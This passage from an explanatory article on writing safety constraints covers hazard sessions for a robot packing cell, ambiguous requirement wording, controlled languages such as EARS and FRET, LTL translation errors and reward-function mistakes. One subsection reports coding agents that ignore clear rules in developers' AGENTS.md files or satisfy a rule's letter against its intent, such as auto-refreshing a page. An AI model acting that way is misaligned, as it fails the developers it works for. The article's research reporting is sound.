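The mix of newcomers and others had no statistically significant effect on the number of ideas, or on how many were relevant, feasible or innovative. An earlier analysis of about half the teams had supported mixing, but the support disappeared when Niknafs and Berry added the rest. They still conclude that a newcomer with training in computing improves a team. Their data support the benefit of computing training better than the benefit of newcomers, because teams with more computing students produced significantly more ideas that were feasible and significantly more that were innovative.

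The two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment. Everyone on the all-newcomer teams had a computing background, compared with an average of one in three people on the teams where everyone knew the domain. Aranda and colleagues also argue that 40 teams were too few, and that a design like this needs more than 100 to detect even a medium-sized effect. So the experiment does not rule out a benefit from mixing.

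The table is more informative about false alarms. Teams made up entirely of newcomers produced about 24 irrelevant ideas each, while teams with one newcomer produced about eight, fewer than the 13 from teams with none. If that pattern is real, including one newcomer among people who know the subject does not lead to many irrelevant ideas, perhaps because the others discourage them. But averages vary widely between teams of this size. The judges also accepted about twice as large a share of ideas from the second batch of teams as from the first, which contained most of the all-newcomer teams, so the 26% could partly reflect that difference.

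Outsiders may contribute different ideas, even if they don't contribute more of them. In an experiment by Kristensson and colleagues, which Aranda and colleagues summarise, 47 people proposed new mobile phone services. Assessors judged the ordinary users' ideas more original and more valuable, while professional developers and computer science students had ideas that were easier to build. Originality helps in finding hazards that nobody has considered. But proposing a phone service is a creative task with no wrong answers, whereas identifying hazards also requires knowing what the machine can physically do.

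### What the standards require

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires people to be competent for their tasks at every stage of such a system's life, including assessing the hazards and writing the safety requirements. It lists knowledge of the process, the sensors and control equipment, safety engineering and the law among the kinds of competence to consider. The standard also calls for formal safety reviews by a team with technical, application and operations expertise, including at least one senior person who was not on the project's design team.

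This brings in someone who is only partly an outsider. A senior engineer from another project has no stake in the design but probably shares the team's assumptions about how plants work. The reviewer could recognise a poorly justified sensor and still overlook the same things as the team.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, divides responsibility by role. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 applies to companies that make robots, and Part 2 applies to integrators, the companies that build robots into working cells. Both parts rely on a risk assessment. Under the 2011 edition of Part 2, integrators had to consult the user about foreseeable hazardous situations, including those affecting people who have no task in the cell, such as a passing cleaner. But "user" in this standard means the organisation that operates the robot, so an integrator could consult a site manager who has not cleared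 a jam in years.

### A session at the packing cell

The hazards below are invented, to illustrate what three people might each name if they made their lists separately.

| Packing operator | Controls engineer | Newcomer from the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| People prop the gate open when jams are frequent | A dirty scanner window reads "empty" | Could somebody kneel where the scanner can't see them? |
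| The belt jerks forward when a jam clears | The arm travels on for a moment after a stop command | What does the arm do when the power comes back after a cut? |
| Two people go in at shift change | The gripper drops its load if the air supply fails | Could the arm reach through the fence? |

Combining the three lists gives a longer one, but a joint session can also add hazards that no participant would have listed alone. When the operator mentions the jerking belt, the engineer may realise that the low-speed command goes only to the arm, and that the belt has its own controller. Someone freeing a parcel could have a hand on a belt that no safety rule covers. Identifying this hazard took both the operator's knowledge of how the belt behaved and the engineer's knowledge of how it was wired.

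The newcomer's question about power cuts could be just as valuable, because neither the operator nor the engineer had a reason to bring it up. The operator may always have been outside the cell when the power returned, and the engineer may have assumed that somebody would check the cell before restarting.

The engineer explains that the question about the fence is a false alarm because the arm's reach ends well short of the mesh. If the newcomer asks ten questions and three people spend four minutes on each, they use two hours of staff time, and perhaps eight of the ten questions are false alarms. On a large plant with hundreds of hazards, sessions like this could take days, and tired experts may start dismissing good questions along with bad ones.

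Still, an answer to a false alarm is often worth recording. "The arm cannot reach the fence" is the kind of assumption Jackson wanted engineers to write down. It will stop being true if somebody fits a longer gripper or moves the fence. Late changes like these caused several of the incidents HSE studied, and a written assumption gives whoever makes the change something to check.

False alarms do more damage if they turn into constraints. A nervous group might respond to the fence question by restricting the arm too much, such as by limiting its speed at all times. A sensible precaution is to let anyone add a hazard to the list but require the operator and the engineer to agree, with a written reason, before it becomes a constraint or comes off the list.

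The case for including a newcomer is plausible but modest. The best controlled test found no reliable benefit, so the case relies mainly on psychological research on expertise and the experience of practitioners like Berry. A company with limited time would probably do better to start with a structured method, a trained interviewer and at least two operators from different shifts. The evidence for these is stronger, although it comes from separate student experiments that measured different things.

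Adding a newcomer to that takes little effort if the session is short and early. Burkinshaw warned that intelligent people do not stay ignorant for long. After a week in the warehouse, the accountant will also avoid the corner of the conveyor out of habit.

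## Writing constraints in ordinary language

Once a group has agreed on a hazard, somebody has to write a constraint to guard against it. Everyone in the group may picture the same safe behavior and still approve wording that permits something else, because they read it with that behavior in mind. This becomes a problem when somebody who wasn't part of the discussion has to program the constraint.

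### Two readings of the packing-cell rule

The rule "The arm must move slowly until the person has left the cell" is ambiguous when two people are in the cell. If Ana goes in to clear a jam and Ben follows her to pick up a parcel, the rule doesn't specify whom "the person" refers to, so it is unclear when the arm may speed up.

| Event | Still inside | If "the person" means whoever went in first | If "the person" means anybody inside |
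|---|---|---|---|
| Ana enters | Ana | Slow | Slow |
| Ben enters | Ana and Ben | Slow | Slow |
| Ana leaves | Ben | Full speed allowed | Slow |
| Ben leaves | Nobody | Full speed allowed | Full speed allowed |

Under one reading, the arm can swing at full speed when Ana leaves, even though Ben is still beside it. The author probably pictured one person clearing a jam, and with only one person there, both readings produce the same behavior. The batch reactor's alarm instruction had a similar weakness, since its two meanings agreed as long as the plant had settled down.

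The word "if" causes similar trouble. "The arm may move at full speed if the cell is empty" permits full speed in an empty cell, but leaves open whether the arm may also move at full speed when somebody is inside. "The arm may move at full speed *only if* the cell is empty" forbids full speed around people, as the safety constraint needs to. In conversation, people often say "if" when they mean "only if", and listeners usually understand them.

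| Sentence | What one reader may understand | What another reader may understand |
|---|---|---|
| The arm must stay still until the gate closes. | After that, somebody may start it. | After that, it starts by itself. |
| The arm must not restart unless the gate is closed. | A closed gate is one of several conditions for restarting. | A closed gate is enough, even with somebody shut inside. |
| All technicians in the cell must hold a key that blocks the arm. | Each technician needs a key. | One key for the whole group will do. |
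| When the gate opens, the arm must slow down. | It slows down immediately. | It slows down after finishing its current movement. |

Vague words cause a different problem. In "The arm must stop if anyone is near the conveyor", "near" has only one relevant meaning but no clear boundary, so an engineer has to choose a distance. "Safe" is worse, because whoever programs "The arm must keep a safe distance" has to make the whole safety decision. That person may know the braking distance but not how far a packer leans over the belt.

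Software can catch some of this. *Rapid requirements checks with requirements smells* (2014) describes a program that flags suspicious wording as soon as an author writes it. The researchers tried it on 336 requirements and 53 use cases from the carmaker Daimler and the chemical company Wacker, and it missed some problems. A program can easily search for "near" and "safe", but it would be unlikely to flag "the person".

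### How professionals read requirements

In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who work with requirements agree on what conditional sentences mean. They showed 12 sentences to 104 practitioners, nearly all in Germany and reading English as a second language. Four sentences described an automatic car door and four described aerospace systems. The other four kept the grammar of the car-door sentences but replaced the events with abstract names, as in "If event A and event B, then event C."

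For each sentence, the practitioners said what happens if the condition does not occur. In 46.9% of the 1,248 answers, they said the result does not occur either, treating "if" like "only if". In 51%, they said the sentence does not define what happens. In the remaining 2.1%, they said the result occurs anyway, which Fischbach and colleagues took as a sign of careless reading.

These sentences described what a system does, not what it is allowed to do, so the split may differ for permissions. If the split were similar, about half the readers of "The arm may move at full speed if the cell is empty" would believe the rule protects people in the cell, and the other half would not.

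The practitioners also disagreed about when the result happens. For one sentence, 34 thought it happens at the same time as the condition, 43 immediately afterwards, and 19 at some indefinite later point. Most took an opening "while" to mean "at the same time", and they disagreed most about sentences that opened with "when" or "if".

Experience did little to make readers agree. Years of working with requirements had no detectable effect on whether they read "if" as "only if". Experience had a weak effect on how they interpreted timing, with newcomers leaning towards "at the same time" and people with four to ten years' experience towards "at some later point".

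Knowing the subject changed people's answers but did not make them more consistent. Based on the published totals, about 18% of answers about the car door placed the result at some indefinite later time, compared with 47% for the abstract sentences with the same grammar. Readers presumably knew that car doors respond quickly and assumed that timing when they read the sentence. Such assumptions help when the writer and reader know the same equipment, but an operator and a programmer at the packing cell may each assume a different timing from experience with different machines.

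Unlike many of the conditionals the practitioners interpreted, the sentences in *How do Quantifiers Affect the Quality of Requirements?* (Winter, Femmer and Vogelsang, 2020) had a correct interpretation. The 51 participants, about half of them working professionals, read sentences with expressions such as "all", "at least" and "exactly" and chose which of three pictures matched.

Almost 60% got the sentence with "more than" wrong, and many of them accepted a picture showing exactly the stated number. Suppose the arm must stop when more than two people are in the cell. A programmer who makes this mistake would stop it when two people are inside, which is merely inconvenient. If the arm may run at full speed when the nearest person is more than two meters away, the same mistake permits full speed at exactly two meters. Wrongly including the stated number rarely matters for a distance, but it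 can for a count of people or failed sensors.

Winter and colleagues recommend "at least" and "at most", which include the number itself. They also recommend positive wording in most cases, because participants made more errors with the negative version of six of the nine expressions. For example, "no less than 5" was harder than "at least 5". Each result comes from a single pair of invented sentences, so the exact error rates may not carry over to real requirements. The groups were too small to analyze the effect of profession, and the experiment did not measure experience.

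Berry and Kamsties, whose work Winter and colleagues discuss, advise against using "all" with a plural noun, because a reader may not know whether the statement applies to each item or to the group. Only about 10% of participants in the experiment misread the "all" sentence. The difference hardly matters in that sentence, which was about registering machines in a database, but it could matter in one about keys that block a robot arm.

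### Controlled languages

A controlled language is ordinary language restricted to fixed sentence patterns. It limits how writers can express themselves so that readers have fewer meanings to choose from. In 2009, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues at the aircraft-engine maker Rolls-Royce published five such patterns in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*. To use them, a writer first decides what kind of requirement they have and then uses the matching pattern. The examples and numbers below are invented for the packing cell.

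| Kind of requirement | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | The [system] shall [response] | The arm controller shall keep the arm inside the fence. |
| Triggered by an event | When [event], the [system] shall [response] | When the gate opens, the arm controller shall slow the arm to 250 mm per second within half a second. |
| Active during a state | While [state], the [system] shall [response] | While the scanner reads "occupied", the arm controller shall keep the arm at or below 250 mm per second. |
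| Response to something unwanted | If [event], then the [system] shall [response] | If the scanner stops responding, then the arm controller shall stop the arm. |
| For an optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall [response] | Where the cell has a second gate, the arm controller shall treat it as an entrance. |

The "while" sentence is a rewritten version of the packing-cell rule. It applies every time somebody enters, covers Ben as well as Ana, and replaces "slowly" with a number. It also uses the opening word that Fischbach's practitioners found clearest.

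EARS does not remove every ambiguity about conditions. In explaining how to read the patterns, Mavin and colleagues write that the system must produce the response "if and only if" the conditions are true. Fischbach and colleagues take this to mean that the response must not occur otherwise, which would forbid the arm from moving slowly in an empty cell. The wording also allows a milder reading, in which the obligation lapses when the cell is empty and the arm may move at any speed.

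Other controlled languages go further and let a computer translate each sentence into logic. Konrad and Cheng's restricted English grammar, for example, has a stiff but unambiguous pattern for deadlines: "Globally, it is always the case that if *gate open* holds, then *arm slow* holds after at most 1 time unit."

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) uses a language called FRETISH, in which an author fills in a series of fields. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, lists the current fields, including an optional one for probability, which the packing-cell rule does not need.

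| Field | What the author decides | Entry for the packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In which mode the rule applies | In occupied mode |
| Condition | What else must be true | (left empty) |
| Component | Which part must comply | the arm_controller |
| Shall | Fixed word | shall |
| Timing | When the response must hold | always |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy arm_speed <= 250 |

The finished rule is "In occupied mode the arm_controller shall always satisfy arm_speed <= 250." FRET generates a temporal-logic formula from it, which here amounts to G (occupied → arm_speed ≤ 250). *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET also uses a simulator, written explanations and diagrams to help people writing rules with subtle differences in meaning.

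Authors can need this help because a word's exact meaning in FRETISH may surprise them. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), a rule that applies "before" a mode is in force only until that mode first begins. An author who writes "Before occupied mode the arm_controller shall always satisfy gripper_empty" may want the gripper to be empty before every visit, but the rule covers only the period before the day's first visit.

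### What industrial trials found

The Rolls-Royce team tried EARS on 36 safety-related requirements from European certification rules for aircraft engines. Rewriting them produced 47 shorter requirements, because some of the originals combined several. By the team's own count, five of the eight kinds of problem it looked for disappeared, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common. The patterns fitted every requirement, but this is weak evidence of coverage, since the team adjusted the patterns as it went.

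The problems that disappeared included omissions, but Mavin and colleagues warn against relying on this result. They had no evidence that they had found other missing requirements. An author who uses a separate pattern for unwanted events might remember to ask what happens if the scanner fails, but she cannot learn from the pattern that technicians climb onto the conveyor.

Researchers at Bosch tested a grammar they had not designed, which makes their results on coverage more informative. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski took 245 requirements from five car projects and asked a requirements engineer to express them in Konrad and Cheng's patterns. The engineer could not express 39 of them (16%). Most of these described something that must be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in "park". Adding three patterns reduced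 the number of requirements that could not be expressed to 14.

Of those 14, eight were too unclear to formalize. One of the eight stated that two torques "depend on the operating state" without saying how. Another five described the product's appearance, and the last concerned several control units when the project was building only one. Finding the eight unclear requirements may have been as valuable as translating the others, because someone could now ask their authors what they meant. A later case study on heavy vehicles, *Reassessing the Pattern Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain*, also found the patterns generally applicable but identified some new difficulties.

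Post and colleagues also had two people translate the same 30 requirements, one with long experience of the domain and one from outside the project. The two mostly chose the same patterns, but their translations sometimes differed. One requirement was that the system should use the value from the bus, the car's internal network, if a locally measured voltage is unavailable. The outsider translated this as written, while the experienced engineer added that the rule applies only when an error becomes active and the bus is working.

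The engineer's version is probably closer to how the car should behave. But neither of its conditions appeared in the original text, so a reviewer would have to know the system to tell a correction from a mistake. The outsider's version follows the text more closely and leaves a visible gap, because it requires a value from the bus even when the bus is off. This is a single example, but it suggests that domain experts may repair an incomplete sentence without telling anyone it was incomplete.

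There is little evidence about learning time. In an informal survey, Post and colleagues found that Bosch engineers could explain sample sentences and apply the patterns, but nobody measured how long this took. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports no "steep learning curve" with FRET for either the formal-methods specialists or the requirements engineers. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), which also concerns an aircraft engine controller, the industrial partner called the tool "very easy to use" and valued it because it "forces you to think about the actual meaning". These comments are encouraging, but they came from people who had chosen to take part and do not show how well a shift supervisor would use the tool after an hour's training.

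Whatever the language, an author still has to choose the right terms and numbers. The condition "while the scanner reads 'occupied'" is clear, but it depends on the scanner detecting everyone. A limit of 250 mm per second is precise but may be too fast for an arm carrying a sharp tool. Post and colleagues recommend a shared dictionary of terms, because an engineer can otherwise invent a name such as "occupied" without defining it.

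### Rules that developers write for AI agents

Software developers now write many constraints in plain language for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. They put them in text files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. Most of the instructions in these files are about how to build and test the software, and limits on what the agent may do are much less common.

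*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of these files and classified 332 by hand. Testing instructions appeared in 75.9% and security instructions in 14.8%. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify a much larger and newer collection. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) looked for individual rules whose violation could cause security or privacy harm.

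| Study | Files classified | What the researchers looked for | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 | Security instructions | 14.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | 20,210 | Privacy and security | 16.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | 20,210 | Reliability and safety | 13.0% |
| Yan | 481 | At least one rule whose violation could cause security or privacy harm | About 42% |

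Yan's figure is higher, probably because it uses a broader definition that includes rules against deleting data or acting without approval, even in files that never mention security as a topic. The figure could still be too low, because Yan's search missed about a third of the relevant rules in a sample of files. In all of these counts, researchers found no security or safety limits in most files. Some developers may set limits elsewhere, such as in the agent's permission settings. Gao and colleagues also found reliability and safety rules more often in files for specific tasks, including 29.7% of files that define specialized assistant agents.

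Some of the rules come from bad experiences. One settings file blocks a command that discards work because such commands "have caused work loss multiple times".

Coding agents can also satisfy a rule in a way its author did not want. *ZORO* (2026) describes a developer's rule that an app must show changes without requiring the user to refresh the page. The agent wrote code that refreshed the page automatically. This followed the rule, but the developer had wanted the app to update without losing the user's place. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns written instructions into automatic checks, gives an example in which a developer bans a tool, intending the ban for one folder, but the check blocks the tool everywhere. ContextCov deliberately takes the strict reading, on the view that developers should write down any exceptions.

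An agent may do the wrong thing even when its instructions are clear. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with 6,541 code changes made by agents. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never. If an agent ignores a clear rule, the fault lies with the agent, not the specification, but a developer who sees only the bad result may find it hard to tell which was at fault.

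Developers usually get no warning when a rule they write has no built-in control to enforce it. Yan compared 870 security rules with the built-in controls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a control that could enforce them, depending on how closely the control had to fit the rule. For example, a permission setting can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking the command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" depends on the model's judgment of what counts as a secret, even though it is worded just as firmly.

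There may be no human reader to raise questions either. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) examined more than 12,000 rule files for the code editor Cursor and found that 95.8% had only one contributor. This is partly unavoidable because many of the files belonged to one-person projects, but it means that most of these contributors wrote rules without a colleague who might have asked what they meant.

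### Does ordinary language suit domain experts better?

Ordinary language makes constraints easier for domain experts to write. A packer can describe a hazard without first taking a course in logic. Post and colleagues considered it "clearly unrealistic" to train everyone who handles car requirements in a formal notation, since the work spans several companies. If only specialists could write constraints, the people who know, for example, that the night shift props the gate open might never contribute one.

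The claim is weaker about whether readers understand the sentence. Readers in the conditionals survey disagreed even about something as familiar as a car door. Asking readers whether a sentence is clear is a poor test, because it can feel clear to someone who has misunderstood it. Participants in Winter and colleagues' experiment rated the "more than" sentence as easier than its negative counterpart, although they misread it far more often.

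A controlled language seems a reasonable compromise for an important constraint, especially if an engineer helps fill in the patterns. However, neither the Rolls-Royce nor the Bosch trial had domain experts write the same rules in both ordinary and controlled language and compared the errors, so it is unclear how many mistakes the patterns prevent. Much of the benefit may come from the conversation that follows when a sentence does not fit a pattern. The supervisor at the packing cell could have part of that conversation without any special language if somebody asks her what the arm should do when Ana has left and Ben has not.

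## Translating constraints into temporal logic and numerical objectives

Suppose the supervisor at the packing cell has decided that the arm must move slowly whenever anybody is inside, including when Ana leaves and Ben stays. Somebody has to write this rule as a formula before a computer can check the arm's software against it. This step can introduce errors even though the rule is now clear, because a formula that follows the English wording closely may permit quite different behavior.

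### Three formulas for the packing cell

Let p mean "a person is in the cell", s mean "the arm is slow", and ¬ mean "not". The sentence "The arm must move slowly until the person has left the cell" seems to translate directly into s U ¬p, which reads "the arm is slow until nobody is in the cell".

This formula fails on an ordinary working day. It applies from the first moment of the trace, and an "until" formula is true as soon as its second part is true. If the cell is empty when the system starts, ¬p is true immediately and the formula requires nothing more, even if somebody walks in a minute later while the arm is swinging at full speed.

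The obvious repair is to apply the rule at every moment when somebody is inside, which gives G(p → (s U ¬p)). This covers people who walk in later. But U still requires the cell to clear eventually, so a trace in which a technician never leaves violates the formula, however slowly the arm moves.

The second formula is equivalent to two simpler ones joined by "and":

- G(p → s): whenever a person is in the cell, the arm is slow.
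- G(p → F ¬p): whenever a person is in the cell, the cell eventually clears.

To see why, suppose somebody is in the cell. "Slow until clear" is true at that moment only if the arm is slow then and the cell clears later. Conversely, if the arm is slow whenever the cell is occupied and the cell always clears eventually, the arm stays slow from any occupied moment until the cell is next empty. The controller can guarantee that the arm is slow whenever the cell is occupied, but not that the cell clears, so the author should keep only G(p → s). This formula doesn't need "until" because it stops requiring the arm to be slow once the cell empties.

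In the traces below, { } means that the cell is empty and the arm is fast. As before, the last moment repeats forever.

| Trace | What happens | s U ¬p | G(p → (s U ¬p)) | G(p → s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } {p, s} {p, s} { } | Somebody visits and the arm is slow | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| { } {p} {p, s} { } | The arm is still fast when somebody enters | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
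| { } {p, s} {p, s} {p, s} | Somebody enters and stays, and the arm is slow | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |

Only G(p → s) gives the right verdict on every trace. The third trace is the most useful test because it exposes the unwanted requirement in the second formula. The author probably pictured the first trace, on which all three formulas give the same verdict.

Some tools build a controller automatically from a formula. Such a tool could turn s U ¬p into a controller that never slows the arm for anyone who enters after start-up. It could not build a working controller from G(p → (s U ¬p)), because people decide for themselves when to leave.

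### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman and colleagues began studying these mistakes after two of them attended a research talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made an error while introducing LTL, and nobody in the audience pointed it out, although some knew the logic. In the resulting 2022 study, participants translated short English sentences into LTL and short formulas into English. Most of the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

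| Group | Preparation | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | Four lectures, a lab and two assignments | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | Some earlier contact with LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 later students | A similar course | 47% | 24% |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. Every group made about twice as many errors when writing as when reading. The true gap may be smaller, because a reader can translate "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" and get it right without knowing exactly what U requires.

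By far the most common writing error was a missing "always" (G), as in writing only p → s for the packing cell. The operator can also be missing inside a formula. Suppose that once somebody presses the emergency stop (e), the arm must stay still (m) from then on. The correct formula is G(e → G m). The formula G(e → m) requires the arm to be still only while the button is down, so the arm may move as soon as the button comes up.

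Participants also added operators that did not belong. Students wrote formulas like G(Red) U (not Red), perhaps because "always red until it is not red" sounds natural. The equivalent for the packing cell is G s U ¬p. If somebody is inside when the system starts, this formula requires the arm to stay slow forever, even after the cell is empty. Others applied a correct requirement at the wrong moment, for instance by assuming that the second half of an "and" or an "if" applied to the next state.

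Some of the 57 students' errors came from how they read the English, not from how they used the logic. In 18 answers, the formula was right for a different but reasonable reading of the sentence, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must first be off. Greenman and colleagues reworded the questions before giving them to the researchers, but this probably does not explain the researchers' lower error rate. None of the 11 later students gave an answer based on an alternative reading, and they still got 47% wrong.

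In a 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues tested four more groups, one of them twice. Three of the groups also worked with a version of LTL for finite traces, which robot planners often use because a robot's task usually ends.

| Group | Preparation | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | Lectures on both versions and an LTL exercise | 38 of 180 (21%) |
| UK students, 2024 | The same | 45 of 180 (25%) |
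| Researchers at a symposium | None provided | 32 of 95 (34%) |
| US students new to LTL | A textbook chapter | 41 of 62 (66%) |
| The same US course, later | One lecture | 76 of 120 (63%) |

This table does not show that students write better formulas than researchers. Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the groups' percentages because the number of questions in each part could differ between groups. The students also did the questions as homework soon after a lecture on the subject, while the researchers had 15 minutes on the first day of a conference and received no explanation of the finite version. Only ten of the 24 researchers finished in that time, and the others may have rushed or come back to it later. The two beginner rows are also hard to compare because the second questionnaire was longer and harder, so performance may have improved even though the score fell from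 66% to 63%.

The best evidence that training helps comes from the UK students of 2023. They also took the 2022 questionnaire, which includes reading as well as writing, and 92% of their answers were correct, a result Greenman and colleagues mention only in passing. The students had chosen an advanced course built around temporal logic, so some of this success probably reflects who enrolled.

Both studies used simple sentences, and participants did not have the verification tools they would use at work. Those tools might catch some of these errors, but they would miss a mistake that an engineer made in both the formula and the software, because the two would still match.

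### What English leaves unsaid

A missing "always" may come from ordinary habits of speech. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), gives the example "The door will open when you approach", which can describe one occasion or what the door does every time. Linguists call the second reading habitual. "The arm slows down when a person enters" is also a habitual sentence, and few people would think of adding "always" to it, but in LTL the specification's author has to write the operator.

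The word "and" can also imply order, as in "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset." In logic, "and" does not specify order, so an author who means "and then" has to add the operator X.

Gordon examined the wrong formulas from the last two groups in the 2022 study to see whether differences like these could explain them. Such differences could explain 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25. The most common problem was confusion between a habit and a single occasion, with eight cases among the researchers and ten among the students. Three of the researchers' mistakes involved "and then", but none of the students' did.

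This suggests that people who know the logic well may still be misled by the sentence they start from. The numbers are small, though, and Gordon labelled all the mistakes alone, after publishing the hypothesis. The labels also don't establish why people made the mistakes. Someone who writes p → s may have read the sentence as describing one occasion, or may believe that LTL applies every formula at every moment. The first person needs to read the English more carefully, while the second needs to learn more about LTL. Gordon acknowledges that some mistakes may have been random slips.

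The idea that everyday language interferes with formal specification is older than these studies. According to Gordon, Vinter proposed it for Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, and ran a large study of the incorrect conclusions people drew from Z specifications. Vinter drew on psychology from the 1970s and studied how people reason about a finished specification, while Gordon studies how people write one.

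### Changing the notation

Replacing symbols with English words may not help if English causes some of the trouble. The 57 students in the 2022 study used Electrum, a language that writes the operator X as "after". Some wrote formulas such as "Red after (not Red)", because "after" connects two events in English. In Electrum, "after" applies only to what follows it, and the tool treated the space before it as "and", so it accepted the formula with a meaning the student had not intended. The course later renamed the operator "next_state", which Greenman and colleagues think was an improvement. The board of Alloy, the modelling tool that Electrum extends, agreed to stop treating these spaces as "and".

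Ready-made patterns seem to help more. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, randomly assigned 215 computing students to one of three notations. One group used LTL. Another used patterns such as "a precedes b" and "a leads to b", which a computer can translate into LTL. The third used an event processing language, in which rules respond to events as they arrive. The students had a week to study a handout and 90 minutes to formalize five sets of rules from lending, hospitals and construction. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during cleaning once lead contamination had been found.

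Three graders marked each answer for whether it captured the intended meaning. The table shows the average marks.

| Participants | LTL | Patterns | Event processing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| Those with at least a year of industrial work | 31% | 49% | 44% |

The last row includes people from the other two rows. The researchers assigned the notations at random, so the differences between columns are better evidence than a comparison between separate studies. Patterns raised the average mark by 16 to 22 percentage points compared with LTL.

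The LTL column is almost the same for all three kinds of participants. Another degree or a year in industry did not make up for a lack of practice with the logic. This matters when a company assumes that general skill will carry over and asks an experienced engineer to write its formulas. The engineer may also not realise that the formulas are wrong. Among the master's students who used LTL, 46% agreed that their translations were correct, although the group's average mark was 31%. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, an earlier paper by Czepa and Zdun, compared how well people understand existing specifications in the same notations.

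Another approach is to let users specify constraints graphically instead of writing formulas. *VISPEC* (Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos, 2015) describes a tool in which the user chooses an option such as "always" or "at least once", fills in time limits and picks a graph that shows the intended behavior. The tool then generates a formula in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. A user cannot simply forget "always", because the first step is to choose when the condition should hold.

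Twenty university students, most with no experience of requirements, and ten engineers from industry used the tool after a 90-second tutorial. They had up to 45 minutes to formalize ten sentences about a car's speed and engine. Specialists graded the formulas from 1 to 5, and the students averaged 4.43 and the engineers 4.76. These marks are high for such a short introduction, but a 4 meant that the formula was inaccurate in a way that debugging software could repair, so a fair number of the students' formulas were wrong.

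Only one of the ten tasks clearly separated the two groups. In that task, the car had to exceed a speed of 80 at some point, and the engine speed then had to stay above 4,000 for 30 seconds. A similar task began with "if", so it required nothing of the engine when the car stayed below 80. Users of the tool expressed this difference by how they connected two boxes on the screen, and Hoxha and colleagues concluded that their tutorial needed to explain it better. Participants did not spend longer on the parts they got wrong, which suggests that they were unaware of their mistakes.

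Hoxha and colleagues did not ask anyone to write the same formulas by hand. They assumed from experience that untrained people could not do it accurately. That may well be true, but without that comparison the study cannot show how many errors the tool prevented. The "experts" were experts in working with requirements and did not necessarily know formal logic.

### Rewards and other numerical objectives

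A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it. Many robots learn from a numerical objective instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one and gradually changes its behavior to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is called a reward function, and whoever writes it specifies what the machine should do.

Suppose an engineer gives the packing arm one point for each parcel and deducts 20 points if it moves fast at any time during somebody's visit. If a fast arm packs 40 parcels during a one-minute visit and a slow arm packs 10, the fast arm earns 40 − 20 = 20 points and the slow one earns 10, so training will favor the fast arm. The formula G(p → s) rules out this trade because no number of parcels can make up for a violation.

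Researchers who use reinforcement learning make this kind of mistake. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 practitioners, mostly graduate students, to train a simulated creature to spend as much time as possible not hungry. The creature moved around a small grid with food and water in different corners, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

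Just over half of the participants (53%) chose numbers that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly in some layouts. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked when the food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Although this ranking of the states seems sensible, the best strategy under these numbers was to drink forever and never eat, because a creature by the water could collect 0.3 points at every step.

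Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the states in this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions. Participants had learned that the program maximizes total reward, but many didn't apply this when choosing the numbers.

Trying several reward functions was not a reliable safeguard. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 participants who had tried more than one and whose final choice worked in the easy layout. Fifteen had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice when the researchers retrained it with at least one standard algorithm. A training run's result depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward function, so a designer can easily blame the wrong one. In a separate test of 5,196 reward functions, the best ones under one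 setting were often not the best under another.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) tested a way to help people set reward weights. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match the preferences of a domain expert who had chosen the better landing in each of 15 pairs of video clips. All participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score for how well these totals agreed with the expert's choices.

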